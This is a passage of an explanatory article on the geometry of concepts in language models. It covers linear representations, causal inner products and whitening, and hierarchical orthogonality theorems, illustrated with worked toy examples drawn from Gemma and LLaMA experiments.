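# How language models represent categories and hierarchies of concepts: simplices, orthogonal subspaces, hyperbolic space and sparse features

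## Concepts as vectors in a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. It represents the text internally as vectors, which are lists of numbers that correspond to arrows in a space with one dimension per number. Much research on these models tries to match the vectors with concepts people recognise, such as the sex of a character or the language of a sentence. Some of this research studies the "is a" relation between concepts, which linguists call hypernymy. For example, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Applied across a whole vocabulary, this relation gives a hierarchy with a few very general concepts at the top and thousands of specific ones at the bottom.

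*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's vectors for animal, mammal and dog relate to one another if the model has learned that a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. The three vectors might point in nearly the same direction. The vector for mammal might instead be the vector for animal plus a component at a right angle to it. Or ordinary flat space might be the wrong geometry for representing this hierarchy.

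### From text to the next token

Models work with tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. A long or unusual name may take several tokens. A word with a space in front of it is a different token from the same letters without the space. Park and colleagues use only the tokens with the space, because a model produces these when it starts a new word. The list of all tokens is the model's vocabulary. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind used in many of the experiments on hierarchy, has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma*).

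The model first replaces each input token with a vector, which is 2,048 numbers long in Gemma-2B. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 18 in Gemma-2B, and each layer adjusts every vector based on the tokens that came before it. The top layer's output at the last position is the final hidden state, written λ(x) for an input text x. The model predicts the next token from this vector alone.

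On the output side the model holds one more vector for every token y in the vocabulary, its unembedding vector γ(y), with the same 2,048 entries. (Gemma uses the same table of vectors for input and output, which saves space. The table has 256,128 × 2,048, or about 525 million, entries, roughly a fifth of the model's parameters.) To score a token, the model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's unembedding vector: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax formula then turns scores into probabilities:

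$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to one.

A small example with a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two entries shows how this works. In their conference slides on the 2025 paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) use the prompt "I have a", with continuations such as "tiger", "dog" and "car". Suppose the first entry of each vector roughly represents being an animal, and the second represents being something people commonly own. The entries of a real model's vectors have no such clear meanings, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose also that the final hidden state after "I have a" is (2, 1).

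| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.665 |
| tiger | (1, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 |
| car | (0, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.245 |

The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores. "Dog" is exp(3 − 1) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "tiger", and removing "car" from the vocabulary or adding a thousand other tokens would not change this ratio. Much of the theory about hierarchies relies on this fact, because it lets us ask what happens to the odds between two animals when the model becomes more likely to mention an animal at all.

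### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its vector space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that differences between words share a direction. For example, "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man", so a single direction represents the change from male to female. The second is that a concept can be read from the hidden state by taking its dot product with a fixed vector, which indicates, for example, how likely the output is to be in French. The third is that a concept can be controlled by adding a vector to the hidden state, which should change that concept and leave the others unchanged.

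The toy model shows the last of these. Adding (1, 0), the animal direction, to the final hidden state changes it to (3, 1). The scores of "dog" and "tiger" both rise by one, to 4 and 2, while "car" stays at 2. The probability of "dog" rises to 0.787, and "tiger" and "car" are now at 0.1065 each. The model is more likely to name an animal than before, but "dog" is still 7.4 times as likely as "tiger".

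Researchers dispute how much of a real model works like this. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which transformer models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature the claim never covered. Results on word analogies also depend on the test. One set of word vectors, GloVe, reportedly solved 75% of the analogy questions in an early evaluation and under 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. For example, a claim about hierarchy might be that the unembedding vectors of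 Gemma-2B encode "mammal" linearly over a stated list of words. Lee and colleagues also note that the softmax formula involves only the final hidden state, so theory built on it covers the last layer and may not hold for earlier ones.

One can estimate a vector for "female" by subtracting the vectors of male words from those of their female counterparts, such as "king" from "queen". This doesn't work for "animal", because no word matches "dog" in every respect except being an animal. In the 2025 paper, Park and colleagues instead estimated a concept vector, which has a definite length as well as a direction, from all the words that fall under the concept. Without lengths, the difference between two vectors would have no fixed meaning. Most of the claims about hierarchy are about differences such as "mammal minus animal", which stands for what distinguishes mammals from animals in general.

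### Hierarchies as nested word sets

Testing these ideas requires a definition of hierarchy that a computer can check. The usual definition uses word sets. A concept's word set contains the tokens that fall under it. The set for mammal includes tokens such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", with plurals and capitalised forms counted separately. One concept falls under another when its word set lies wholly inside the other's. Every token in the mammal set is also in the animal set, so mammal is the child and animal is the parent.

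Contrasts between concepts also fit into this hierarchy. The contrast between dog and cat falls under mammal, because both words are in the mammal set. The contrast between dog and eagle does not fall under the contrast between bird and mammal, because dog is a mammal and eagle is a bird.

The definition depends only on which words belong to which set, not on whether the sets are meaningful. Park and colleagues give the example of a "child" set containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a "parent" set that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The parent contains the child, so the pair meets the definition of a hierarchy, though not a meaningful one.

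For meaningful ones researchers mostly turn to WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller started at Princeton University in 1985. Its builders grouped words by hand into synsets, sets of synonyms that share one meaning, and linked each synset to the more general ones above it. One chain runs:

dog → canine → carnivore → placental mammal → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal

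Each synset has a label such as mammal.n.01, where "n" marks a noun and "01" the first sense of the word. The word set for a synset contains its own words and those of every synset below it, so the sets are nested, and "dog" appears in all eight sets along this chain.

WordNet is not a perfect tree, because some synsets have more than one parent. Park and colleagues pick one parent in these cases. WordNet's categories also don't always match everyday ones. The groups directly under animal include chordates and invertebrates, where most people would expect fish and insects. Words with several senses are another problem, because WordNet files "bat" under both animals and sports equipment, while a model has one unembedding vector for the token. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), Nava and Wyart deal with this by keeping only words that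 have a single sense among their candidates. A word set made of single tokens also excludes names that take several. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth, who falls under baseball player.

### Angles and shapes

Most claims about concept vectors are about angles. The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them, so dividing it by both lengths isolates the angle. The result is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the toy model, "dog" and "car" have a cosine of 2/(√2 × 2) ≈ 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. "Dog" and "tiger" are orthogonal even though both are animals, because the animal component they share adds 1 to their dot product and their opposite values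 for ownership subtract 1. The angle between two word vectors therefore depends on both what the words share and how they differ. Stretching the axes also changes angles, so researchers usually measure them after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the unembedding vectors the same variance in every direction.

When several concepts form a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, their concept vectors have a convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the vectors with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The convex hull of a finite set of points is called a polytope. For example, the hull of two points is a segment, and the hull of a square's four corners is the filled square. A simplex, the simplest kind of polytope, is the hull of k points that do not fit into fewer than k − 1 dimensions. Three points that do not lie on one line form a triangle, and four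 that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. A square is not a simplex because its four corners lie in a plane.

Park and colleagues define a category's representation as the polytope whose corners are its members' concept vectors. For mammal, bird and fish, that would be a triangle in the 2,048-dimensional space of Gemma-2B, provided the three vectors do not lie on a line.

### Right angles in 2,048 dimensions

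Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular, unlike in two or three dimensions. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 0.02 when d is 2,048. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and scale the second to length one, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the first entry is the square root of that average, 1/√d.

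The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d. This is 0.71 in the plane, where random pairs have all sorts of angles, 0.1 in 100 dimensions, and 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, which corresponds to an angle of about 88.7 degrees. In Gemma-2B's space, the cosine of a random pair exceeds 0.044 in absolute value only about one time in twenty. A cosine of −0.2 would be unremarkable in the plane, but in this space it is about nine times the typical size, so Park and colleagues are right to treat such a value as far from chance.

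Near-orthogonality is useful to a model because a space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors, far fewer than the 256,128 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, but for vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. It also makes cosines between concept vectors harder to interpret. A cosine close to zero may come from a relation between the concepts or from the number of dimensions, in which case two concepts chosen at random would have given the same result.

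### Rival accounts of the geometry

Park and colleagues (2025) hold that a parent's concept vector is orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's, because making an animal more likely should not shift the odds between a mammal and a bird. Critics on the forum LessWrong argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this orthogonality and the polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Nava and Wyart trace the geometry to word statistics, since words that are close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in text. Other researchers place trees in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with radius. Lee and colleagues note that it can hold a tree in fewer dimensions than flat space needs. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's internal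 vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, examine whether nested concepts such as animal and mammal get separate entries or are merged.

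## The causal inner product and whitening

Whether two concepts are orthogonal depends on the inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so determines all lengths and angles. The dot product is the most familiar one, and every other inner product has the form u·(Mv), where M is a symmetric matrix that gives each nonzero vector a positive length. A language model's predictions do not determine which inner product to use, so anyone who reports a right angle between "animal" and "mammal minus animal" has to name the inner product and justify the choice.

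### Same probabilities, different angles

Take any invertible matrix A and any vector γ₀, and replace the model's vectors with

$$g(y) = A\,(\gamma(y)-\gamma_0), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of A. The new score of a token is ℓ(x)·g(y) = λ(x)·γ(y) − λ(x)·γ₀. The two matrices cancel, and γ₀ takes the same amount off every token's score, so every token keeps its probability in every context.

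The angles do change. Here is an invented vocabulary of four tokens, "king", "queen" and the French "roi" and "reine", in its original form and after two such changes, both with γ₀ = (1, 1).

| | Original | A with rows (1, −½), (0, 1) | A with rows (1, −1), (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | (1, 0) | (1, ½) | (1, 1) |
| king | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
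| roi | (2, 3) | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| reine | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Scores, in that order | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 1, 3 |
| Male to female | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| English to French | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Angle between the two | 63° | 90° | 117° |

All three versions give "king" a probability of 0.032, "queen" 0.237, "roi" 0.087 and "reine" 0.644. The training loss depends only on the model's probabilities, so it is the same for all three.

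Some of the structure survives. "Queen" minus "king" equals "reine" minus "roi" in every column, so each version has one direction for sex and one for language. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts the common measurements by which transformations preserve them. Every invertible A preserves rank, span and the containment of one subspace in another, but only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, angles and orthogonality. In a hierarchy, then, whether three concept vectors form a triangle or lie on a line does not depend on the inner product, but whether two vectors are at right angles does. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, reports a related theorem: under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

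Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of vectors, and that the angles between them are facts about the resulting model. But they ask anyone who relies on these angles to show that they stay the same across training runs. Training may also favour some solutions over others that predict equally well, a tendency known as implicit bias. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) connects the existence of linear concept directions to the softmax, the standard training loss and the implicit bias of gradient descent.

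### Concepts that vary freely

A model's predictions do not determine the inner product, so Park and colleagues chose one based on meaning. Their 2023 paper defines a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the sex of the person mentioned or the language of the output. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable because a word cannot be switched to both French and Russian at once.

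A causal inner product is an inner product under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. In the table, the dot product is causal only in the middle column.

The definition also resolves a mismatch between the two kinds of vector in the model. A concept has one direction among the unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", and another among the hidden states, which is the vector to add to move the prediction from male to female without changing the language. In the original column these differ. Adding the unembedding direction (2, 0) to the hidden state raises the score of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it also raises "roi" over "king" by 2, which pushes the output towards French. Adding (2, −1) instead still raises "queen" over "king" by 4, but does not change the score of "roi" relative to "king", because its dot product with the language direction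 (1, 2) is 0. In the middle column, this intervention becomes (2, 0), the same as the unembedding direction. In the last column it becomes (2, 1), which again differs from the unembedding direction.

Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If M is the matrix of a causal inner product, multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by M gives its hidden-state direction. The hidden-state direction for sex, for example, must have a positive dot product with the unembedding direction for sex and a dot product of zero with the unembedding direction of every separable concept. M times the unembedding direction for sex meets both conditions by the definition of a causal inner product. If d − 1 separable concepts together with sex span all d dimensions, no other direction meets both conditions. The theorem needs d − 1 such concepts for each concept it covers, which is 2,047 in Gemma-2B.

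### Estimating it by whitening

Park and colleagues used a statistical assumption to find M because they considered it infeasible to estimate thousands of concept directions and solve for a matrix that makes the separable pairs orthogonal. If a token is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, the token's dot products with the hidden-state directions of two separable concepts should be uncorrelated. The assumption is about the vocabulary, not running text, where French passages might well be disproportionately about men.

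If the assumption holds, and d mutually separable concepts span the space, then the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors determines M up to d free numbers. These numbers set how widely the vocabulary spreads along each of the d concepts. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing them and set them all to 1, which amounts to assuming the same spread along every concept. The right angles among the d concepts do not depend on this choice, but the angles between other vectors do. With it, M is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the change of coordinates is

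$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

Whitening subtracts the average unembedding vector, finds the axes along which the vocabulary varies independently, and divides by the standard deviation along each axis. The ordinary dot product of two whitened vectors is the estimated causal inner product of the originals.

For the four tokens in the table, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.25). Multiplying the sex direction (2, 0) by this inverse gives (2, −1), the hidden-state direction found above. Whitening puts sex and language at a right angle because each combination of the two appears once in the vocabulary. Without "reine", the only French word left is male, so sex and language are correlated in the token list. Whitening the remaining three tokens puts the two directions at 60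 degrees, although the concepts have not changed.

Real vocabularies have gaps like this. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. One gap among tens of thousands of tokens has little effect on the estimate, but the estimate does depend on the overall mix of tokens, since an obscure word fragment counts as much as "dog".

Subtracting the average matters for a single concept such as "animal", whose vector needs an origin, but it cancels out in contrasts such as "queen" minus "king". A word that doesn't name an animal should have a dot product of about zero with the animal vector. In the 2025 paper, Park and colleagues justify the subtraction by noting that it brings a random word's projection on any direction close to zero. Later theoretical work, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), starts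 from the same transformed space.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the estimate on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries. They used 27 concepts, each with between 4 and 63 pairs of words. Most of the concepts came from a standard set of word analogies, such as verb to past tense or country to capital. Four were language pairs, and one paired frequent words with rarer synonyms.

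They first tested whether each concept had a direction by averaging the vector differences for all but one of its word pairs and projecting the left-out pair's difference onto that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation from a thing to its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

They then computed the causal inner product for every pair of concepts. Most values were close to zero, which on its own is weak evidence in 4,096 dimensions. The exceptions are more informative. The ten verb concepts formed a block of related directions, as did the four language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish capitalise similarly while German capitalises all nouns.

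Park and colleagues also confirmed that dot products with the hidden-state directions of separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This check adds less than it seems to, because they computed those directions by multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix, which makes the covariance between the dot products equal to the causal inner product they had already measured.

The steering experiment used 15 prompts that "king" would complete, such as "Long live the". Adding the hidden-state direction for male to female raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" and left the odds of "King" relative to "king" unchanged. The change in the log-odds between two tokens is the dot product of the added vector with the difference of their unembedding vectors, whatever the prompt, so the 15 prompts are not independent tests. The ranking of all tokens does depend on the prompt. After "Long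 live the", strong enough steering made "queen" the most likely token and moved "king" out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest steering put "woman" first and "queen" second.

### Whitened against ordinary angles

The ordinary dot product worked better on LLaMA-2 than one would expect from the invariance argument. Park and colleagues found that it "somewhat works" there, with most separable concepts already close to orthogonal. They suggest that initialisation or some regularising effect of training may keep the unembedding vectors spread fairly evenly in all directions. Whitening still reduced some overlaps and increased others. The frequent-to-rare direction overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the dot product, and whitening shrank these overlaps. English-to-French had little overlap with the other language pairs under the dot product, but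 whitening gave it a large overlap with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, as expected for pairs that share French.

On Gemma-2B, the angles between concept vectors reflected the concepts' meanings after whitening, but not under the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same table for input and output vectors, which could give the origin a meaning of its own.

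The same contrast appears for hierarchies. In the 2025 paper, Park and colleagues estimated concept vectors for the WordNet nouns in Gemma-2B twice, once after centring and whitening and once after centring alone. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child–parent difference was close to zero across the hierarchy with whitening, but not with centring alone. The claim of hierarchical orthogonality in Gemma-2B therefore applies to whitened vectors. The result is consistent with whitening revealing a structure that the original coordinates distort, but also with the critics' view that whitening produces right angles by itself.

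### Objections to the definition

A causal inner product must make separable concepts orthogonal, but the definition doesn't constrain other pairs. An inner product that made every pair of distinct concepts orthogonal would therefore also be causal, though this is only approximately possible when there are more concepts than dimensions. A table of near-zero values thus satisfies the definition without showing that the geometry follows meaning. For LLaMA-2, the evidence that it does depends on the blocks of larger values among related concepts.

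Word pairs are another weak point. The theory treats the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" as a pure sample of one concept, sex, but the words also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring ranks in a pack of cards. Averaging over pairs such as "actor" and "actress" reduces the effect of these incidental differences, but the male-to-female direction in LLaMA-2 came from only 11 pairs. Some tokens are also ambiguous. For example, the French words "bas" and "est" are also pieces of "basalt" and "estuary". Park and colleagues acknowledge that this ambiguity adds a lot of noise and that they have no way to remove it.

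Like the rest of the softmax theory, the estimate covers only the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. Yao and colleagues show that a different form of the problem arises inside the model. Transformers compare positions in the text using two sets of vectors, queries and keys, and in standard attention one can transform both with matching invertible matrices without changing any output. The cosine between two keys can therefore change while the model computes the same thing. This transformation does not affect the main hidden states, so the angles between them may still be meaningful.

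### A geometry that changes with the context

Whitening uses the same matrix for every prompt. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) instead treat two hidden states as close when they produce similar probability distributions over tokens, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small changes to a hidden state, this divergence depends on the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it in that context. Whitening weights all tokens equally, so the two covariances agree when the hidden state is zero and every token is equally likely.

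Each hidden state has a dual vector, the average of all unembedding vectors under the same weights. A linear probe, a vector that reads a concept off the hidden state, belongs with the dual vectors, so adding a probe directly to the hidden state mixes two kinds of object. Park and colleagues add it to the dual vector instead. In practice they move the hidden state in many small steps, at each one multiplying the probe by the inverse of a slightly adjusted version of the current covariance matrix. This is the 2023 paper's method with a new matrix at every step. The adjustment is necessary because the model often puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. If only "father" and "uncle" are likely, the covariance contains no direction that leads to "mother".

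The paper compares this method with plain addition of the probe on Gemma-3-4B, a later Google model. One prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to turn the next verb into its third-person form. The new method moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while plain addition gave much of it to unrelated tokens such as "to" partway through the shift. Across the concepts tested, the new method disturbed unrelated predictions less. The paper also criticises the earlier steering tests for measuring only the odds between chosen pairs of tokens, which can stay fixed while a third token takes probability from both.

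These experiments cover contrasts such as English and French or dog and cat, but not parent and child concepts. With a covariance that depends on the prompt, a parent's vector could be orthogonal to the child–parent difference in one context but not in another.

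## The functional view: parent concepts are orthogonal to what separates their children

Adding a vector for "animal" to a model's final hidden state should make "dog" and "robin" more likely without shifting the odds between them, just as the animal direction did for "dog" and "tiger" in the three-token example. A vector that also shifted those odds would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal". Park and colleagues (2025) turn this requirement into a definition and derive the geometry of a hierarchy from it. Their view is functional because it starts from what a concept vector does when used to steer the model. All vectors below are in the transformed coordinates of the previous section, where the ordinary dot product serves as the causal inner product.

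### Which concepts a vector must leave alone

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. A binary feature has two values, such as "animal" and "not animal". A binary contrast sets two attributes against each other, such as mammal ⇒ bird. A categorical concept has any number of values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}.

Definition 2 in their paper calls an attribute z subordinate to w if Y(z) ⊆ Y(w), where Y(w) is the word set of w. A concept with several values is subordinate to another concept if all its values are subordinate to the same value of the other. The contrast between "car" and "flower" is therefore subordinate to the animal feature, because both are subordinate to its value "not animal".

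The 2023 definition of a concept's direction protected only causally separable concepts, those that can take any combination of values. Animal and mammal are not separable, since no word names a mammal that isn't an animal. Under the old definition, a vector for "animal" could therefore favour mammals over birds and still qualify. Definition 3 closes this gap. A vector $\bar\ell_W$ represents a binary concept W if, for every hidden state ℓ and every α > 0,

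$$P(W=1 \mid \ell+\alpha\bar\ell_W) > P(W=1 \mid \ell) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Z \mid \ell+\alpha\bar\ell_W) = P(Z \mid \ell)$$

for every concept Z that is either subordinate to W or causally separable with it.

The second condition requires the probability of a mammal, given that the word is either a mammal or a bird, to stay fixed, and the proofs use it in this form. The plain probability of a mammal can't stay fixed, because it rises when an animal becomes more likely and the odds between kinds of animal don't change. Separable concepts need the same conditional reading. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.10, "car" 0.45 and the French "voiture" 0.45. Multiplying the weight of every animal word by nine changes these to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The total probability of English words rises from 55% to 75%, although "car" and "voiture" are still equally likely.

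### Every animal is equally an animal

Definition 3 has a strong consequence, which Park and colleagues prove as Theorem 4. If a binary feature for w has a representation with unit direction $\bar\ell_W$, there is a constant $b_w > 0$ and a choice of origin such that

$$\bar\ell_W\cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y \in Y(w)\\ 0 & \text{if } y \notin Y(w)\end{cases}$$

Every word for an animal has the same projection on the animal direction, and every other word in the vocabulary has a projection of zero.

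The proof uses the fact that adding $\bar\ell_W$ changes the log-odds between two tokens $y_1$ and $y_0$ by $\bar\ell_W\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$. The contrast between two animal words, such as "dog" and "cat", is itself a concept subordinate to the animal feature. Adding $\bar\ell_W$ must therefore leave the odds between them unchanged, so any two animal words have the same projection onto it. The same is true of any two words that are not animals, such as "car" and "flower". All animal words therefore share one value, and all other words share another. Since adding the vector must make animals more likely, the value for animal words must be larger, and $b_w$ is the difference between the two.

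Moving the origin along the direction then sets the lower value to zero without changing any probability. All concepts must share the same origin, and Park and colleagues show that in a d-dimensional space, d features with linearly independent directions determine it uniquely.

### From a direction to a vector with a length

Definition 3 determines only the direction of $\bar\ell_W$, because any positive multiple of it also meets the definition. Theorem 4 gives a natural length, the distance $b_w$ between a concept's words and all other words along that direction. In Definition 5, Park and colleagues define the concept vector $\bar\ell_w$ as the vector of length $b_w$ in the direction of $\bar\ell_W$. If several directions qualify, they use the one with the largest $b_w$. The dot product of the concept vector with the vector for each of the concept's words is then $b_w^2$, the square of the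 concept vector's length.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose a vocabulary contains only words for mammals, at (2, 2), words for birds, at (2, −2), and words for plants, at the origin.

| Word | Position | Dot product with animal (2, 0) | With mammal (2, 2) | With bird (2, −2) | With mammal − animal (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| robin | (2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
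| fern | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Dog" and "robin" must have the same projection on the animal direction, so it runs along the first axis. Both words project to 2 on it, which makes the animal vector (2, 0). "Robin" and "fern" must have a projection of zero on the mammal direction, so it is perpendicular to (2, −2). "Dog" projects to √8 ≈ 2.83 on it, so the mammal vector is (2, 2). Theorem 4 holds for all three concepts. Adding the animal vector to a hidden state raises the scores of "dog" and "robin" by 4 each. This multiplies their odds against "fern" by about 55 and doesn't change the odds between them.

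With lengths fixed, one can add and subtract concept vectors. The difference bird − mammal is (0, −4), and adding it raises "robin" by 8, lowers "dog" by 8 and leaves "fern" unchanged. Park and colleagues prove in general that the difference between two concept vectors represents the contrast between the concepts. The lengths also affect angles. Mammal − animal is (0, 2), which is at a right angle to the animal vector. If the mammal and animal vectors were both scaled to length one, their difference would be at 112.5 degrees to the animal vector.

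### Hierarchical orthogonality

Theorem 8 generalises that right angle. It has four parts, all of which assume that the concept vectors involved exist.

| Part | These two are orthogonal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_z-\bar\ell_w$, where z falls under w | animal, and mammal − animal |
| (b) | $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_{z_1}-\bar\ell_{z_0}$, where both z's fall under w | animal, and bird − mammal |
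| (c) | $\bar\ell_{w_1}-\bar\ell_{w_0}$ and $\bar\ell_{z_1}-\bar\ell_{z_0}$, where both z's fall under one of the w's | animal − plant, and bird − mammal |
| (d) | $\bar\ell_{w_1}-\bar\ell_{w_0}$ and $\bar\ell_{w_2}-\bar\ell_{w_1}$, where w₂ falls under w₁ and w₁ under w₀ | mammal − animal, and dog − mammal |

Part (a) is hierarchical orthogonality, and its proof starts from the last column of the word table above. By Theorem 4, the dot product of the child–parent difference $\bar\ell_z-\bar\ell_w$ with a word is $b_z^2-b_w^2$ for words under z, $-b_w^2$ for the other words under w, and 0 for everything else. In the example these are 4, −4 and 0. Adding the difference therefore changes the odds between mammals and the other animals, but not the odds among words within either group or among words outside the animals. The difference represents the contrast "other animals" ⇒ "mammals", which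 is subordinate to the animal feature, so by Definition 3 adding the animal vector must leave this contrast unchanged. Park and colleagues conclude that the animal vector is orthogonal to the difference, since otherwise adding the animal vector would change the contrast.

Subtracting two instances of (a) gives (b), which formalizes the opening intuition about mammals and birds. Part (b) also implies that the parent's vector is perpendicular to the polytope that its children form. Part (c) holds because mammals and birds are all non-plants, so the plant vector, like the animal vector, must not change their relative odds.

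Part (d) follows from Pythagoras' theorem and its converse. By (a), the parent's vector and the child–parent difference are the two short sides of a right triangle whose long side is the child's vector, so the squared length of the difference is the child's squared length minus the parent's. In a three-dimensional version of the example, animal is at (2, 0, 0), mammal is at (2, 2, 0), and a concept "dog", with its own small word set, is at (2, 2, 2). Their squared lengths are 4, 8 and 12. Mammal − animal then has a squared length of 4, dog − mammal also 4, and dog − animal 8. Since 4 + 4 = 8, the first two differences are orthogonal by the converse.

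Each step down the hierarchy adds a component at a right angle to the vectors of all the concepts above it. The vectors therefore grow longer with depth, and the cosine between a parent and a child is the parent's length divided by the child's. In the example, the cosine between animal and mammal is 2/2.83 ≈ 0.71.

### A gap between Theorem 4 and the right angle

The last step in the proof of (a) needs more than Theorem 4. The theorem gives $\bar\ell_{animal}\cdot(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{robin}))=0$, so the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between two word vectors. Part (a) is about the difference between two concept vectors, which may point in a different direction. Park and colleagues connect the two differences with "the property of the causal inner product", the match between a concept's unembedding direction and its hidden-state direction. They proved this property in their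 2023 paper from the orthogonality of causally separable concepts. A parent and a child are not causally separable, but the 2025 proof extends the property to them without a separate argument.

A change of coordinates shows why this matters. If we move "robin" to (2, 0) and keep "dog" at (2, 2) and the plants at the origin, we have applied an invertible linear transformation to the first version, so with the matching change to the hidden states every probability stays the same. The animal vector is still (2, 0), because "dog" and "robin" both have 2 as their first coordinate. The mammal vector is now (0, 2), whose dot products with "dog", "robin" and "fern" are 4, 0 and 0. Definition 3 and Theorem 4 still hold, but mammal − animal is (−2, 2), which is at 135 degrees to the animal vector.

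With only mammals, birds and plants, hierarchical orthogonality holds exactly when the vectors for "dog" and "robin" are at a right angle. Clean steering is possible whether or not they are. It therefore guarantees a right angle between a parent and a child–parent difference only when combined with a suitable inner product. The theory doesn't establish whether whitening provides such an inner product for parents and children in an actual model, so this has to be measured.

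### Siblings at a right angle

Park and colleagues expect siblings such as mammal and bird to have a "substantial" cosine, because both vectors contain the animal vector. In the two-dimensional example, however, the cosine is zero, because the shared animal vector contributes 4 to the dot product and the child–parent differences, (0, 2) and (0, −2), contribute −4.

The numbers are not a lucky choice. Divide each concept vector by its squared length, so that its dot product is 1 with its own words and 0 with all others. Every animal in the example is either a mammal or a bird, so the rescaled mammal and bird vectors add up to the rescaled animal vector:

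$$\frac{\bar\ell_{animal}}{\|\bar\ell_{animal}\|^2} = \frac{\bar\ell_{mammal}}{\|\bar\ell_{mammal}\|^2} + \frac{\bar\ell_{bird}}{\|\bar\ell_{bird}\|^2}$$

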